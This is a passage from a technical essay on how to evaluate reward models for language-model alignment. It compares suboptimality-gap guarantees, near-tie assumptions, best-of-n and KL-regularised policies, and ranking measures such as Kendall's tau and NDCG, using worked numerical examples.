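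The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that $\Delta_{\min}$ is positive over all prompts, and that the developer knows its value, which is needed to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values when $\Delta_{\min}$ is unknown. Even when the assumptions hold, $d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ can be enormous. With 4,096 features and a smallest margin of 0.1, it is about 1.7 billion labels.

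Their experiment used far fewer labels. They fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a practical variant called ADPO, which uses a human label when the model predicts a small reward difference and otherwise trains on the model's own predicted label. With 32,000 human labels, ADPO averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, against 58.7 for ordinary direct preference optimization with 62,000, though it scored lower on three of the six. This is decent evidence that developers can use fewer human labels, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't be directly applied to ADPO, and benchmark scores don't measure the suboptimality gap.

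### Faster rates from a fixed dataset

Wang and colleagues give similar results for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of earlier actions. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to reach an average loss of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the smallest margin $\Delta_{\min}$ is positive and the data cover what an optimal policy does, the number is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon\Delta_{\min})$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, that reduces 10,000 samples to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

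If every situation and action that an optimal policy needs also appears in the data with probability at least $P$, about $1/(P\Delta_{\min}^2)$ samples are enough to find an exactly optimal policy. One pessimistic algorithm achieves all these rates without knowing the margin in advance. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds that nearly match.

Their setting is tabular, meaning the algorithm learns about each situation separately. This fits language models badly. With a million equally common prompts, $P$ is at most one in a million, so a margin of 0.1 would require about 100 million samples. A reward model can need far fewer, because all prompts share its weights.

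*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a procedure closer to what developers do. The developer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and trains a KL-regularised policy on it. In the online version, the developer then collects the next comparisons from that policy, with no bonus for exploring uncertain responses. Earlier work proved that the total loss of this online procedure, measured against the best KL-regularised policy, grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang instead measures the average gap of the response that the reward model scores highest. By this measure, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. For a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons sampled from the reference model, the expected gap is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$.

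The proof has three steps:

1. The assumptions imply that any reward function in the developer's class either has an average gap of zero or has one above some fixed positive level.
2. A function with a positive average gap must also predict the labels worse than the true reward does, by at least some fixed amount $\gamma$ in the training loss.
3. The probability that a random dataset hides a difference of this size falls exponentially with $n$.

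The exponential rate can still be very slow. When all rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and the developer collects pairwise comparisons, the proof gives $c=\gamma^2/[128(\log 2+2)^2]$. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the bound takes about nine million comparisons to fall by a factor of $e$. The real procedure may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but in that case the bound doesn't explain its speed.

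Kang's assumptions are also strict. The true reward must belong to the class of reward functions the developer considers, and the best response to each prompt must beat every other response by a fixed margin. This margin must exist under every function in the class, including the true one, so a class fails if it contains a function that gives every response the same score.

For the simulation, Kang generated random problems with 20,000 prompts and six responses each, looking for one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt. The first 46 failed, which shows how rare a uniform margin can be even with six responses. The 47th had a smallest margin of 0.27, and its average gap was close to zero well before 100 rounds of online learning. With a fixed dataset, an exponential curve fitted the gap's decline better than a curve proportional to $1/n$. As Kang notes, the simulation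 doesn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, because the fitted class included the function that gives every response the same score.

### Near-ties between responses

For almost any good answer a language model can produce, there is another that differs by only a comma or a synonym. Labelers may be exactly indifferent between the two. If the two are tied for best, Kang's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a unique best response. Ji et al. and Wang et al. allow exact ties because they define the smallest margin only over responses strictly worse than the best.

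All three guarantees become weak when labelers have only a very slight preference. A margin of 0.001 means that labelers pick the better response 50.025% of the time. In the majority-vote example, $T\Delta^2/8$ doesn't reach 1 until there are eight million labels. A developer who considers only a few clearly different responses for each prompt is more likely to meet the assumption, but someone would still have to check the margin on every prompt. Zhao and Jun's own guarantee has the same restriction, because they assume that the smallest margin is positive over all pairs in their pool, including any in which neither response is the best.

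Kang defends the assumption by pointing out that people can hardly distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards. This is a good reason not to worry about choosing the wrong one, but the theorem still excludes near-ties. A more direct solution is to ignore small losses. In the majority-vote example, the probability of losing more than 0.2 is at most 14% after 400 labels and 0.04% after 1,600, whatever the margin. A pair with a margin below 0.2 can't cause a loss that large, so this guarantee needs no assumption about near-ties.

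Another solution is to assume that near-ties are uncommon across prompts. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper bound for neural-network reward models under a condition of this kind, which keeps the best response's probability of winning a comparison well away from one half. They attribute the improvement to clearer labels and say it doesn't depend on how the reward model is fitted.

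Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition in a form that lets margins come arbitrarily close to zero. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in true reward between the best response to prompt $x$ and the next best. In the one-step case, their condition is

$$P\big(0<\Delta(x)\le\delta\big)\le(\delta/\delta_0)^\alpha\qquad\text{for every }\delta>0.$$

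A larger $\alpha$ means near-ties are rarer. Every problem satisfies the condition with $\alpha=0$, and a problem whose margins all exceed some fixed level satisfies it with $\alpha=\infty$.

If the reward estimates have errors of about $a$, most of the greedy policy's mistakes will be on prompts with margins below about $2a$. The probability of drawing such a prompt is at most of order $a^\alpha$, and each mistake there lowers the reward by at most about $2a$, so the average gap is of order $a^{1+\alpha}$. If $a$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the average gap shrinks like $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$, which is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ for $\alpha=0$ and $1/n$ for $\alpha=1$. For $\alpha=\infty$ it falls exponentially.

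Hu and colleagues argue that one should generally expect $\alpha=1$ when situations vary continuously. They tested this on a simulated problem with two actions, with 64 to 512 observations and 70 runs at each sample size. On logarithmic axes, the average loss fell with a slope of $-0.96$, close to the $-1$ expected for a rate of $1/n$.

Their data contain observed rewards instead of comparisons, but the argument above needs only an accurate reward estimate. They also assume a short list of actions, which is a bigger difference. If nearly every prompt has two excellent responses that differ by a synonym, near-ties are the normal case and $\alpha$ could be close to zero. Their condition is still the most plausible of these for language models, because a few near-ties don't invalidate it. With $\alpha=0$, it gives only the ordinary rate.

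### What the maximum over prompts adds

Hu and colleagues' faster rate applies to the average gap, but the worst-case gap can behave differently on the same problem. Suppose each prompt has two responses, and the difference between their feature vectors has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. The true weights also have length 1. If the fitted weights are off by a small angle $\epsilon$, in radians, the greedy policy picks the worse response on a share $\epsilon/\pi$ of prompts. The largest loss on any prompt is about $\epsilon$, and the average loss over all prompts is about $\epsilon^2/(2\pi)$.

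An error of 0.1 gives a worst-case gap of 0.1 and an average gap of 0.0016. With 100 times as many labels, the error typically falls to about 0.01. The worst-case gap then falls to 0.01, a tenth of its earlier value, and the average gap falls to 0.000016, a hundredth. The worst-case gap shrinks more slowly because it is a maximum over prompts, not because of a supremum over problems, since the problem is the same throughout. There are prompts with margins of every size down to zero, so the maximum always falls on one that the fitted weights only just get wrong. A loss of 0.01 hardly matters, since a labeler would prefer the better response only 50.25% of the time.

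The choice between the worst-case and the average gap can also change which algorithm looks best. Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB on synthetic problems with 20-dimensional features and 10 responses per prompt, repeating each experiment 10 times. They used three nonlinear reward functions, based on a square, a sine and a cosine, and compared Neural-ADB with random sampling, APO and several versions of Mehta and colleagues' methods. The version of Neural-ADB that picks its second response optimistically had the smallest average gap on all three functions, but they claim the smallest worst-case gap only for the square and the sine.

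The cosine reward always lies between $-1$ and 1 and oscillates quickly, so a single badly misjudged prompt can bring the worst-case gap close to its limit of 2. This limit may have hidden real differences between the methods, and with 10 repeats the difference may also be partly noise. Either way, the disagreement comes from how the two measures combine prompts, not from a theorem about hard problems.

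Zhao and Jun are therefore right that most published bounds ignore how easy a problem is, but better proofs can fix this when the margins are large enough. Their objection to judging a policy by its worst prompt is about the measure itself. In the example with directions in the plane, no sharper analysis of the same estimate would make the worst-case gap fall faster than $1/\sqrt T$. To get a faster rate, a developer would have to change the measure, either by averaging over prompts, which can hide a rare disaster, or by ignoring losses that are too small to matter.

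## What the gap leaves out about responses below the best

Zhao and Jun's second complaint is that the suboptimality gap doesn't depend on how a reward model orders the responses below the best one. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026), the same paper under another title, gives the example of a prompt with three responses. A reward model that identifies the best of the three has a gap of zero, even if it can't tell which of the other two is better. Zhao and Jun think this matters for alignment because a reward model has to do more than identify the best response.

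The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose a prompt has $K$ responses, with no ties in true reward or in score. The greedy policy returns the top-scoring response, so the gap is the same for all $(K-1)!$ orderings of the rest. That is 2 orderings for three responses, 40,320 for the nine that OpenAI's contractors sometimes ranked, and about 1.3 trillion for 16. A gap of zero means that the best response outscores each of the others. With 16 responses, this determines the order of only 15 of the 120 pairs.

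This complaint doesn't apply when there are only two responses, because a reward model that finds the better one has ordered them both. Zhao and Jun's formal setup has two responses per prompt, and they split longer lists into pairs. If we treat each pair as a separate prompt, the worst-case gap becomes the largest margin of any inverted pair. For the prompt with three responses, that is 0.95 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B. The formula for the gap hasn't changed, but Model B now has the smaller gap because the policy chooses between the two responses in each pair instead of among all three.

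Some benchmarks also ignore the order of the lower responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct response out of four. The order of the three incorrect responses doesn't affect the result, which is reasonable if they are equally useless, but less so if one is a proof with a slip in its last line and another is nonsense. For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the benchmark instead requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, and also rewards a model for scoring the correct answers close together.

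### The same two reward models under three policies

Whether the lower ranks matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. The table shows the average true reward obtained with Model A and Model B on the prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 1.00, 0.95 and 0. The last column is for a reward model whose scores equal the true rewards.

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Correct scores |
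|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice from all three | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Higher-scored of two different random responses | 0.667 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| KL-regularised, $\beta=1$, uniform reference | 0.582 | 0.820 | 0.821 |

Model A's small lead under the greedy policy disappears when the policy draws two different responses and keeps the one with the higher score. A third of the time, the draw consists of the second and third responses, and a policy using model A returns the third, which earns no reward. With model B, the policy wrongly returns the second response when the draw consists of the first and second, but this lowers the reward by only 0.05.

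The KL-regularised policy returns the worst response 41% of the time with Model A and 16% of the time with Model B. Its average reward is 0.582 with Model A and 0.820 with Model B. Picking a response at random, as the reference model does, earns 0.65, so training on Model A makes the policy worse than the reference model. Both policies are equally far from the reference model in KL divergence because their probabilities are the same three numbers in a different order. The difference in reward therefore comes entirely from which response gets which score.

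Model A becomes the better choice when the developer optimises hard enough. With a uniform reference model, the KL-regularised policy does better with Model A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.017. If best-of-n draws responses independently, with repeats possible, it does better with Model B from $n=2$ to $n=7$ and with Model A from $n=8$ onward. Both policies are close to the greedy policy by the time Model A is better.

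The KL-regularised policy depends on the lower ranks for much the same reason as best-of-n does. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a procedure that draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the KL-regularised policy. When scores lie between 0 and 1, its average score falls short of the policy's by at most a fraction $M/(M+n)$, where $M$ depends on $\beta$ and the scores. For Model A and Model B with $\beta=1$, $M$ is about 0.29, so with ten draws the shortfall is less than 3%.

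*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the reference model and $n$. A correct ranking isn't enough for the KL-regularised policy, which also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose a reward model scores the three responses 1, 0.01 and 0. The order is right, but with $\beta=1$ the policy earns 0.778, less than with Model B, which inverts a pair.

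### The loss of best-of-2 is a sum over inverted pairs

An exact formula gives the true reward lost to a reward model's mistakes when it chooses between two drawn responses. The prompt has $K$ responses, response $i$ has true reward $r_i^*$, and we draw two different responses with every pair equally likely. We measure the loss relative to a perfect reward model choosing from the same two.

If the reward model orders the drawn pair correctly, it returns the better response and the loss is zero. If it inverts the pair, it returns the worse response and the loss is their margin, $|r_i^*-r_j^*|$. Averaging over the $K(K-1)/2$ possible draws gives

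$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}|r_i^*-r_j^*|\;\mathbf 1\{i,j\text{ inverted}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for an inverted pair and 0 otherwise. Model A inverts one pair with a margin of 0.95, so its loss is $0.95/3$, or 0.317. Model B inverts one pair with a margin of 0.05, for a loss of 0.017. These are exactly the differences between 0.983 and the two models' rewards in the table.

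If a language model draws the two responses independently with probabilities $p_i$, each pair of different responses gets weight $2p_ip_j$ instead, and drawing the same response twice adds nothing to the measure. An inversion between two common responses therefore counts more than one between two rare ones.

The margin in the formula separates Model A from Model B, but the two models tie under the ranking loss in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), which counts every inverted pair once. When more responses are drawn, the positions of the inversions in the ranking also matter. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the pairwise error rate can't bound the expected loss uniformly across problems.

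### How often the lower ranks decide

With a real language model, the best response is usually missing from the sample, and the output then depends on how the reward model ranks the other responses. If the reference model produces the best response with probability 0.01, a sample of 16 responses omits it with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. A developer would need to sample 299 responses to include the best one 95% of the time, and about three million if its probability were one in a million.

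Even with perfect scores, best-of-n usually returns a response below the best. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) ranks responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows that perfect selection from $n$ samples reaches an average rank of $n/(n+1)$, or about the 67th percentile for two samples and the 94th for 16.

It doesn't follow that every lower rank matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of best-of-n as

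$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $u$ is a response's percentile by reward-model score and $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of the responses at that percentile. The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the returned response's percentile. For best-of-2 it equals $2u$, so the weight rises steadily from the lowest score to the highest. The table shows how quickly it shifts towards the top.

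| Samples | Returned response is in the bottom half | In the top 10% | In the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 99.9% | 47% |

With 16 samples, shuffling the bottom half of a reward model's ranking would have almost no effect, but the order within the top tenth matters a great deal. Zhao and Jun want a reward model to capture the relative quality of all responses. Best-of-16 needs less than that, but much more than the very top of the ranking, which is all the gap measures. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same curve $Q$ outside the top share $\delta$ of scores, the average true rewards they produce under best-of-$n$ differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true rewards. For $\delta=0.01$ and $n=16$, that is at most 15% of the range.

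In a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, the lower ranks matter even more. The model has one large list of responses, with true rewards drawn from a normal distribution, and each prompt makes a random part of the list admissible. To show what comparisons can achieve, they pick a set of responses, compare every pair once, and let the policy return the highest-scoring admissible response from that set. Any subset might be admissible, so the policy needs the order of the whole set.

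With 300,000 noiseless comparisons, this procedure can fully order 774 responses. Suppose the list contains only these, and each is admissible with probability 0.01, so a typical prompt has about eight to choose from. A policy that knows the full order earns about 1.4 standard deviations more than a random choice. A policy that can identify only the best of the 774, and otherwise guesses, earns about 0.03 standard deviations more than a random choice, because the best response is admissible on only one prompt in a hundred. Both policies have a gap of zero when all 774 responses are admissible.

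### Measuring the gap on the responses drawn

A defender of the gap can reply that these examples compare the policy with a response it never had the chance to return. We could instead compare it with the best response in the draw. Let $S$ be a draw of $n$ responses to a prompt $x$, let $\hat y_S$ be the one with the highest score, and average over draws:

$$\mathrm{DrawnGap}_n(x)=\mathbb E_S\Big[\max_{y\in S}r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,\hat y_S)\Big].$$

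For $n=2$, this is the sum over inverted pairs. For draws of one, two and three different responses, Model A's gaps are 0, 0.317 and 0, while Model B's are 0, 0.017 and 0.05. When the draw contains every response, the result is the original gap.

I think this reply succeeds, and the theory carries over too. If a reward model estimates every difference in true reward to within $b$, the greedy choice from any subset loses at most $b$, by the same three steps as for the full set. The model also correctly orders every pair whose true rewards differ by more than $b$. Das and colleagues' proof for APO bounds the error for every pair on every prompt, so their guarantee also covers draws, though they state it for a choice from the full set. The second complaint is therefore a good reason not to judge a reward model by its greedy choice alone, but it is a weaker objection to algorithms whose proofs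 bound the error on every pair.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measure something very close to the drawn gap in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts and used programs to check which were correct. For each draw size from 1 to 32, they compute the squared difference between the correctness of the chosen response and that of the best response in the draw, then average over draws and sizes. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change the size of the difference, and the result is the average drawn gap.

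Zhao and Jun's experiment with best-of-8 also compares drawn gaps. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and reward models trained on different selections of comparisons each picked one response per prompt. Two other reward models scored the picks. Every method chose from the same eight responses, so if one method's average score is higher than another's, its drawn gap is smaller by the same amount. Zhao and Jun's greedy algorithm scored higher than all five alternatives with both judges at each of three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals include zero. For each prompt, a method's result depends only on which of the eight responses its reward model scores highest.

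A developer doesn't need fresh samples for every draw size. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an unbiased estimate from one fixed pool. If we sort $M$ responses from the lowest score to the highest, best-of-n returns the one in position $k$ exactly when the draw contains it and takes the other $n-1$ from the $k-1$ below. The probability is

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

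With two draws from three responses, the top-scoring response is selected with probability 2/3 and the middle one with probability 1/3. Model A ranks the worst response second, so its expected reward is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times0$, which is again 0.667.

Finding the true rewards is the expensive part. Frick and colleagues could get the 81,760 correctness labels they needed because programs could check answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. For essays or personal advice, a developer would have to pay people to grade the whole pool or rely on a judge model, whose errors would affect the result. Still, people can grade a pool of 32 responses, so a developer can measure the drawn gap even when the original gap can't be measured.

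The drawn gap also depends on which language model generates the responses and how many are drawn. Frick and colleagues used four language models, partly because a reward model may judge one model's responses less accurately than another's. If every response in a draw is equally bad, the drawn gap is zero, since no reward model could have chosen better. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts where all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, along with most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. Their averages therefore describe prompts where the choice of response matters, which may be a small part of what users send.

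### Fixed candidate sets

The original gap is enough when a system always chooses from the same complete set of responses. Suppose a company has 20 approved replies to customer questions, scores all 20 for every question and sends the highest-scoring one. Reordering the other 19 would never change what a customer receives.

In that situation, even training can concentrate on the best option. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2021) gives an example with four options and two sets of predicted costs that have the same squared error, but only the first set leads to the best option. A loss that only compares the best option with each of the others is 0 for the first set and 4 for the second. The order of the three remaining options doesn't affect this loss.

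A system that sends only one item may still choose from a different set each time. *Learning to Rank For Push Notifications Using Pairwise Expected Regret* (Yue, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter chose which post to send to a user's phone. Twitter sent only the top-scoring post, but the candidates changed each time, so a post that ranked fifth in one set could be the best in the next. The paper's training loss weights each pair by the probability that the better post is the best in its set, multiplied by the difference in how likely the user is to open the two. It beat earlier losses in a simulation with 60 candidates per set and in an experiment on real users. A company with 20 approved replies would face the same problem if some were sometimes unavailable, because the best remaining reply could then be any of the 20.

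## Ranking losses that score the order of all responses

Most alternatives to the suboptimality gap start from the pairs of responses that a reward model ranks in the wrong order. They differ in how heavily they penalize each pair.

### Counting inverted pairs

Zhao and Jun treat preference learning as classification, in which the reward model only has to get the sign of $z^\top\theta^*$ right for each pair. Its sign error on a pair with difference vector $z$ is

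$$\mathrm{err}(z)=\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{sign}(z^\top\hat\theta)\ne\mathrm{sign}(z^\top\theta^*)\},$$

which is 1 if the pair is inverted and 0 otherwise. Their goal is zero sign error on every pair in the pool, so a single inversion counts as failure. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, applies a similar standard to each prompt. Its exact-match rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model orders every pair correctly. Model A and Model B each invert one pair, so both fail.

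*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* adds the errors up instead. Number the $K$ responses to each of $L$ prompts from best to worst, and let $\hat\sigma_i(j)$ be the position in which the reward model ranks response $j$ to prompt $i$. The inverted-pair loss is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf 1\{\hat\sigma_i(j)>\hat\sigma_i(k)\}.$$

The paper used this loss to compare ways of choosing which lists people should rank. One test simulated human rankings of five answers to each of 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers. Ordering five answers at random inverts 5 of the 10 pairs on average.

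If $d$ is the share of pairs that a reward model inverts, Kendall's tau is $\tau=1-2d$. Tau is 1 for the correct order, $-1$ for the reverse, and 0 on average for a random order. Model A and Model B both invert one pair in three, so both score 1/3. Without ties, tau gives the same information as the share of correctly ordered pairs. To test how well models judge instruction-following, *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses a version of tau that adjusts for ties. The reward model InternLM2-20B-Reward averaged 0.04, which would mean ordering 52% of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

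Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between a response's true rank and its rank by score, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

Model A and Model B each move two responses by one place, so both have a Spearman correlation of 0.5. Spearman's correlation penalizes large displacements more than Kendall's tau does. Swapping the best and worst of nine responses lowers Kendall's tau 15 times as much as swapping two neighbours, and lowers Spearman's correlation 64 times as much. But Spearman's correlation measures distance in places, not in reward, so the second response counts as equally far from the first and the third, although the differences in true reward are 0.05 and 0.95.

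### Weighting each pair by its margin

We can account for the size of each mistake by adding up the margins of the inverted pairs, as in the formula for the loss of best-of-2 but without dividing by the number of pairs. This sum of margin-weighted inversions is 0.95 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted accuracy, in which each correctly ordered pair counts in proportion to its difference in true score. On this measure Model A gets 0.525 and Model B gets 0.975. The paper compares eight methods for turning crowdworkers' comparisons into a ranking. In one dataset, workers had judged which of two faces was older, and the true ages were known. The best method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly and had a weighted accuracy of 87.4%, so the average age difference in an inverted pair was about 60% of the average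 over all pairs.

The weighting hardly changed which method looked best. On a second dataset, which contained reading passages, one method rose from fourth place to second, but it led the next method by only 0.02 percentage points. All eight methods probably make similar mistakes, whereas Model A and Model B make very different ones.

### Giving more weight to the top

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best response gets the highest score. On the prompt with three responses, Model A has a top-1 accuracy of 1 and Model B has 0. Model B would still have 0 if it had put the worst response on top, because top-1 accuracy ignores the size of the mistake. Top-k accuracy only requires the best response to be among the $k$ highest-scoring ones, so both models have a top-2 accuracy of 1. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports top-1 accuracy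 as well as pairwise accuracy because top-1 accuracy is closer to how developers use best-of-n.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure in information retrieval, combines rewards with positions. Let $r^*_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the response that the reward model ranks in position $i$, and let $g$ be a function that turns rewards into gains. Then

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{g(r^*_{(i)})}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}\text{ of the correct order}}.$$

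The first three positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50. With the true rewards as gains, the correct order has a DCG of $1+0.95\times0.63=1.60$. Model A ranks the third response above the second, so its DCG is $1+0+0.95\times0.50=1.475$ and its NDCG is 0.922. Model B's DCG is $0.95+0.63+0=1.58$, and its NDCG is 0.988.

Swapping two neighbours lowers DCG by the difference in their gains times the difference in their position weights. Model B's mistake is at the top, where the weights differ by 0.37, and Model A's is lower down, where they differ by 0.13. The difference in weights is therefore 2.8 times as large for Model B's mistake, but the difference in gains is 19 times as large for Model A's, so Model A has the lower NDCG. If the second response had a true reward below about 0.74 instead of 0.95, Model A would have the higher NDCG.

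The choice of gains can also reverse the result. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses NDCG to check whether reward-model rankings match the performance of the resulting policies, and computes the gains from ranks. Applied to the three responses, its formula gives gains of 7, 3 and 1. The top two responses then differ in gain by twice as much as the lower two, so Model A scores higher, with an NDCG of 0.972 compared with 0.843 for Model B.

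Another problem with using true rewards as gains is that NDCG changes when we add a constant to every reward. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes no preferences, but it raises the NDCG to 0.990 for Model A and 0.998 for Model B. Model B still scores higher on this prompt, but when we average over many prompts, the constants affect how much each prompt counts. We can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's lowest true reward from all the true rewards on that prompt.

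Two groups have used NDCG to train language models directly. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) trained on lists of eight responses, labeled by another reward model. Because NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, it provides no useful gradient, so the paper replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) does something similar with a sorting network.

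### Matching the measure to the use

| Measure | Correct order | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality gap | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Top-2 accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Inverted pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Tie |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Margin-weighted inversions | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | B |
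| NDCG, gains from true rewards | 1 | 0.922 | 0.988 | B |
| NDCG, gains from ranks | 1 | 0.972 | 0.843 | A |

The gap and top-1 accuracy suit a system that always picks from the same complete list, and the gap is more informative because it includes the size of the loss. If a person makes the final choice from a shortlist of $k$ responses, top-k accuracy measures how often the shortlist includes the best one. Inverted pairs and Kendall's tau suit a developer who uses the reward model to label pairs for later training, since each inversion becomes one wrong label. Spearman's correlation doesn't correspond to any common policy and is mostly useful as a summary of the whole order.

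We can replace NDCG's logarithmic weights with the probability that best-of-n returns the response in each position. The DCG is then the expected true reward of best-of-n. If best-of-n draws two different responses from the three, dividing its expected reward by the expected reward under the correct order gives 0.68 for Model A and 0.98 for Model B.

The usual logarithmic weights fit best-of-n poorly. They give the second position 63% of the top position's weight, but when best-of-n draws from a pool of 32 responses, the second position should get 97% for $n=2$ and 52% for $n=16$.

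None of these measures is enough to judge a reward model for a KL-regularised policy, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Near-ties and noisy labels

A plain count of inversions penalizes misordering two nearly tied responses as much as misordering two with very different rewards, even though near-ties are the hardest pairs to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* compared learning from the original rewards with learning from rewards spaced evenly in the same order. Even spacing made the reward model considerably more accurate, especially with little data, and accuracy improved most on the pairs whose original margins were smallest. The same reward model can therefore have very different accuracies on two test sets just because one contains more close pairs.

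Measuring accuracy against human labels reduces this problem. Inverting a pair with margin $\Delta$ lowers the expected accuracy on that pair from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, a loss of $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$. The loss is 0.025 for the pair that Model B inverts and 0.44 for the pair that Model A inverts. If each of the three pairs has one label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, the expected accuracy is 65.5% for a perfect reward model, 64.7% for Model B and 50.7% for Model A.

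Noisy labels therefore weight errors by margin automatically, so Model A and Model B no longer tie. If the developer collects many labels for each pair and uses the majority, the labels become more reliable, near-ties count for more, and both models move towards an accuracy of two thirds.

*RMB* (2024), a reward-model benchmark, tried weighting accuracy by label confidence. If the confidence in a label is $c$, a reward model that agrees with the label gets credit $c$ and one that disagrees gets $1-c$. When $c$ is the probability that a labeler would give that label, this credit is the expected accuracy on a fresh label. The weighting moved ArmoRM from second to fifth among eight reward models in pairwise accuracy. *RMB* found that it did little to improve how well the benchmark's results matched best-of-n performance on other tasks, so it may not help much in practice.

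A simpler remedy is a tolerance, which ignores pairs with margins below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, Model B makes no mistakes on the two remaining pairs and Model A makes one. The developer has to know roughly how large the margins are, and must accept that a margin of 0.099 is ignored while one of 0.101 counts in full. Two different orders can also get the same perfect score. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) shows that this always happens when some pair has a weight of zero, but a tolerance is meant to allow this for near-ties.

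### When the true rewards are unknown

Margin weights require more information than the order of the responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* questions whether that information exists, because if people only make comparisons, a numerical reward may have no meaning beyond the order it implies. This objection is weaker when several people judge each pair. If 72% prefer one response, then $2\times0.72-1=0.44$ is a usable weight whether or not their preferences come from a numerical reward. With only one label per pair, a developer needs a model to estimate each pair's weight.

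*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores instead. For each pair that the reward model ranks incorrectly, the error margin is the score of the rejected response minus the score of the preferred one. It is 0.95 for Model A and 0.05 for Model B, which match the true margins only because we built the example that way. In general, the error margin measures how confident the reward model was in its mistake, not how much the mistake harms the user. It also doubles if we double every score, so we must put two reward models' scores on the same scale before comparing their error margins.

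People may also disagree about the order itself. Shejole and colleagues give each worker $s$ a competence $\beta_s$ between $-1$ and 1, and assume that the worker prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_s[r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2)])$. A worker with $\beta_s=0$ answers at random, and one with $\beta_s=-1$ tends to give the wrong answer. When they added fake workers to the faces data until 44% of all workers were fake, methods that estimate competence degraded much less than the plain Bradley-Terry model.

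This works because each face has one true age. But if half of the annotators want short answers and half want long ones, their disagreement doesn't come from incompetence, and a single order would misrepresent both groups. A developer could instead compute Kendall's tau separately for each group.

### When most responses are poor

Suppose a prompt has two good responses and eight poor ones. Of the 45 pairs, 28 consist of two poor responses. A reward model that ranks both good responses at the top in the right order, but reverses the order of the poor ones, gets only 17 pairs right and has a tau of $-0.24$. It would still work well for a developer using best-of-n with a large $n$.

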